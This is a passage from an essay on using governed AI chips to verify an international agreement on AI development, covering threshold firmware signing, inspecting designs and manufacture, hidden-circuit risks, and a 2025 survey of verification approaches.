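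Opponents have a much better case against kill switches and expiring licences, because a foreign government could use either to shut down a buyer's data centres without reading any data.

### What rival states would need

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development and wanted governed chips to help enforce the agreement, neither would accept the other's word for what the chips do. They would need a vendor that cannot sign firmware alone, designs that both can inspect, and a way for both to check how the chips are made.

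Threshold signing, or a rule that requires several separate signatures, could meet the first condition, but only if each state controls a signature that the chip requires. The Clipper chip's keys were split between two agencies, but both belonged to the same government, so the split would not have reassured a foreign buyer. Caliptra's optional second signature, from the chip's owner, would protect a Chinese buyer against firmware that NVIDIA had signed under American orders. To protect the United States as well, the chip would need to require signatures from the vendor and both governments. If each of the three had a 0.1 chance of refusing or being unreachable, about 27 per cent of urgent updates would fail:

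1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

The method is well understood, so the main obstacle is political. Each government would be giving a rival a veto over security fixes.

A veto is of little use to a government that can't tell what it is approving. Crypto AG's customers could not see the weakness in their machines, and even with Dual_EC's design published, outsiders could not tell from it who knew the secret number. Both states would therefore need the firmware's source code, a reproducible build and the design of the circuits that check signatures. NVIDIA is unlikely to show a Chinese agency its whole accelerator, and American export controls restrict sharing such technology. The two states could more easily agree on a small guard processor or a separate monitoring device, which they could design together. Britain and Norway took a similar approach in nuclear disarmament research, jointly building a detector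 that confirms facts about a warhead without revealing its design.

Manufacture is probably the hardest condition to meet. For a simple device, the states could order many copies and let each side choose at random which ones to install and which to take apart. An advanced accelerator is harder to check this way because it has billions of transistors. To recognise a hidden circuit, inspectors would also need the original layout, which the vendor wants to keep secret. In addition, most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

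The other two conditions also depend on this one. A hidden circuit could accept a secret command without checking any signatures, even if both states had approved the published design and every update.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 survey, therefore describes six largely independent approaches, only one of which uses the chips' own security features. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. A state that had secretly altered the chips would still have to evade detection by the attached devices and keep its own staff quiet. But according to the survey, many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.
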